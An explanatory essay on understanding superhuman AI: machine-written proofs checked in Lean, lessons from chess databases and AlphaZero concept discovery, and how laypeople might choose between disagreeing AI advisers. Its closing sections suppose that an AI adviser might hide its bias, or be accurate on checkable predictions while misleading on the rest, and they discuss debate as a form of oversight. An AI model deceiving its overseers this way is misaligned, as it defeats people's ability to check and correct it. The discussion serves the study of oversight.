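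OpenAI released an AI-written proof on 6 October 2026, along with a version that had been checked in Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, started reading it at once. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published some of her first reactions in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). She thought the paper was too badly written for anyone to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied. She asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a clear statement of what the central device did, and it assembled one from claims scattered throughout the paper.

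The device is a code, which spreads a piece of information over many places so that a checker who looks at only a few of them can usually catch a cheat. Earlier attempts at a proof had used two well-known codes and got stuck. The AI's code, which Moshkovitz called "some alien craziness", was completely new.

Three weeks later it looked less alien. Moshkovitz had studied the proof closely with Khot and other leading researchers, again with help from GPT-6 Astra, and could describe the new code as a familiar one, the Hadamard code, with an added noise test. In November she gave a three-hour public lecture explaining where earlier attempts had failed and how the new code avoids their problems. According to *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), the lecture didn't reach the soundness analysis, which shows that cheats get caught and plays the same role as the one-half in the test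 with two networks. Other experts were still writing more readable versions of the whole proof.

This process went faster for a second conjecture. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers have no large advantage on a certain class of yes-or-no problems. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) presents a proof by an unreleased Anthropic model. Lean also checked this proof. When Aaronson wrote about it in November, other experts had already understood it, and four of them had written an exposition. Aaronson himself didn't understand it yet, but he believed it because Lean had checked it and those experts had gone through it.

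Some of the difficulty in these cases comes from bad writing, which people can fix. *Product Expansion of Random Codes via Analytic Techniques* (2026) uses a proof from ChatGPT that was "not readily understandable" until the researchers restructured and rewrote it.

It matters that people keep studying machine-produced proofs, even when Lean has confirmed the results. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines 38 of the 372 groups of problems in OpenAI's release, looking for methods to reuse. One of them, a lemma about simple logical circuits, led to a theorem that the original paper hadn't stated. Lean's confirmation alone would not have helped anyone find that theorem. Many of the release's results also had no Lean check, and one of these, on the Hodge conjecture, had to be withdrawn because of a sign error.

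### Perfect chess that nobody could explain

Chess players have been trying to learn from superhuman play for half a century. An endgame database gives the result of perfect play for every position with up to a certain number of pieces. Programmers build it by working backwards from every checkmate, a method similar to the one used to solve draughts.

Chess textbooks treated queen against rook as a routine win. In the late 1970s, a computer using Ken Thompson's database for that ending defended so strangely that Walter Browne, the US champion, failed to beat it within the 50 moves the rules allow. He studied the ending for a few weeks, tried again and won on the last permitted move. So an expert could learn something from perfect play in a fairly simple ending.

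Experts could not master longer chess endings. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé said that in endings where the win takes more than 200 moves, a grandmaster would do no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. No one has found a set of ideas that would let a person work out the moves.

The database is no help because it lists results without giving reasons or connecting similar positions. A neural network such as AlphaZero's, by contrast, has to choose moves in positions it has never encountered, so it must learn patterns that many positions share. Some of these patterns might be ideas that people could learn.

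### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for such ideas. When AlphaZero considers a position, its network produces thousands of internal numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a weighted combination of these numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered and rejected, and searched for a simple combination whose value stayed higher throughout the chosen line than in the rejected ones.

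This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless, so they applied two filters. First, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They dropped the concept if it didn't improve, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Second, they kept only concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in games between people, which removed 27 per cent of what was left.

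Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, but no explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
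| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king, so White can sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out better. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose.

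The results are encouraging but far from conclusive, because only four grandmasters took part and there was no comparison group who studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues accept that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A position also counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, whether or not the player understood the reason for it. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concepts in words, but admit that their descriptions may not fully capture them.

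The first filter also means that the grandmasters saw only concepts that had proved easy to teach to another AI. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but some may have been real knowledge that is hard to pass on. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a hint of this in another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human chess concepts in its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people don't have, or the same ideas in a form that is harder to detect.

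### Choosing between experts

For most important decisions, there is no proof to check or perfect play to copy. Suppose a coastal town has to decide whether to build a sea wall or move inland over the next 50 years, and two AI systems, both far more capable than any human engineer, give opposite advice.

People have always faced a milder version of this problem. In *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described a layperson's trust in experts as necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have evidence that those reasons are good, and he lists five places to look for it.

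| Evidence | What the townspeople might ask about two human engineers |
|---|---|
| Arguments | Who answers the other's objections? |
| Agreement | What do other engineers think? |
| Credentials | Who has the better qualifications? |
| Interests | Does either of them own a building company? |
| Track record | Whose earlier predictions came true? |

Novices usually can't judge the premises of an expert's argument, but Goldman thinks they can notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other has no reply. They should give much less weight to speed and polish, which a well-coached witness can also have. When two AI systems argue and one is much stronger, even unanswered rebuttals are poor evidence, because the stronger system might win from either side.

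Two equally capable systems would make a fairer contest. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. They showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could in theory settle the same exact questions as in Shamir's theorem. For less exact questions, the hope is that each debater will steer the argument towards a weak point the judge can check. The dispute over the wall might come down to how fast the sea has risen at the harbour since 1990, which the townspeople could look up. But it might also come down to how much they should sacrifice for people not yet born, which no measurement would settle.

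**Agreement.** Goldman shows that a second opinion adds nothing if the second expert would agree with the first whether or not the first was right, as a guru's followers would. Suppose each AI system would recommend the wall 90 per cent of the time if the wall were the better choice and 30 per cent of the time if it weren't. If the townspeople start out 50 per cent confident in the wall, one recommendation should raise their confidence to 75 per cent, and a second, independent one should raise it to 90 per cent. But if the other systems are copies of the first, the townspeople should stay at 75 per cent however many agree. Systems from different companies are not copies, but they learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent systems.

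**Credentials.** A qualification is only as reliable as whoever awards it. Human examiners could certify that a system knows at least as much as they do, which doesn't help people choose between two systems that both know far more. Another AI system could examine them, but then people would need a reason to trust the examiner.

**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The townspeople can still find out who built each AI system and who would profit from its advice. A system's own goals, if it has any, are much harder to discover. Clear evidence of bias is still a good reason for distrust, but a more capable adviser could hide its bias better, so finding none is only a weak reason to trust it.

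**Checking a track record** works best for a more capable mind, because it doesn't require understanding the expert. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert can judge it now, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. Someone who makes many such predictions and keeps being right must know something, even if nobody else can tell how they do it.

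For a 50-year plan, though, the townspeople would have to wait 50 years for the first result. They could ask each system for predictions they can check sooner, such as the height of next winter's floods or the wall's cost after two years. Accurate answers would be evidence that a system is reliable, but weaker evidence about its advice for later decades, when the climate, the economy and the technology may all have changed. A system that wanted to mislead them could also give excellent advice on everything they could check.

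Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the usual safeguards on expert power rest on the unstated assumption that experts and their overseers have roughly similar ability. A parliament can leave interest rates to a central bank because its members can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. If the gap in ability were large enough, an adviser would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it. Safeguards that normally work separately would then weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the adviser.

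Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that superior knowledge doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. Even if the townspeople were certain that one system was right about the floods, they could reasonably decide to accept the risk and stay where their families had always lived.
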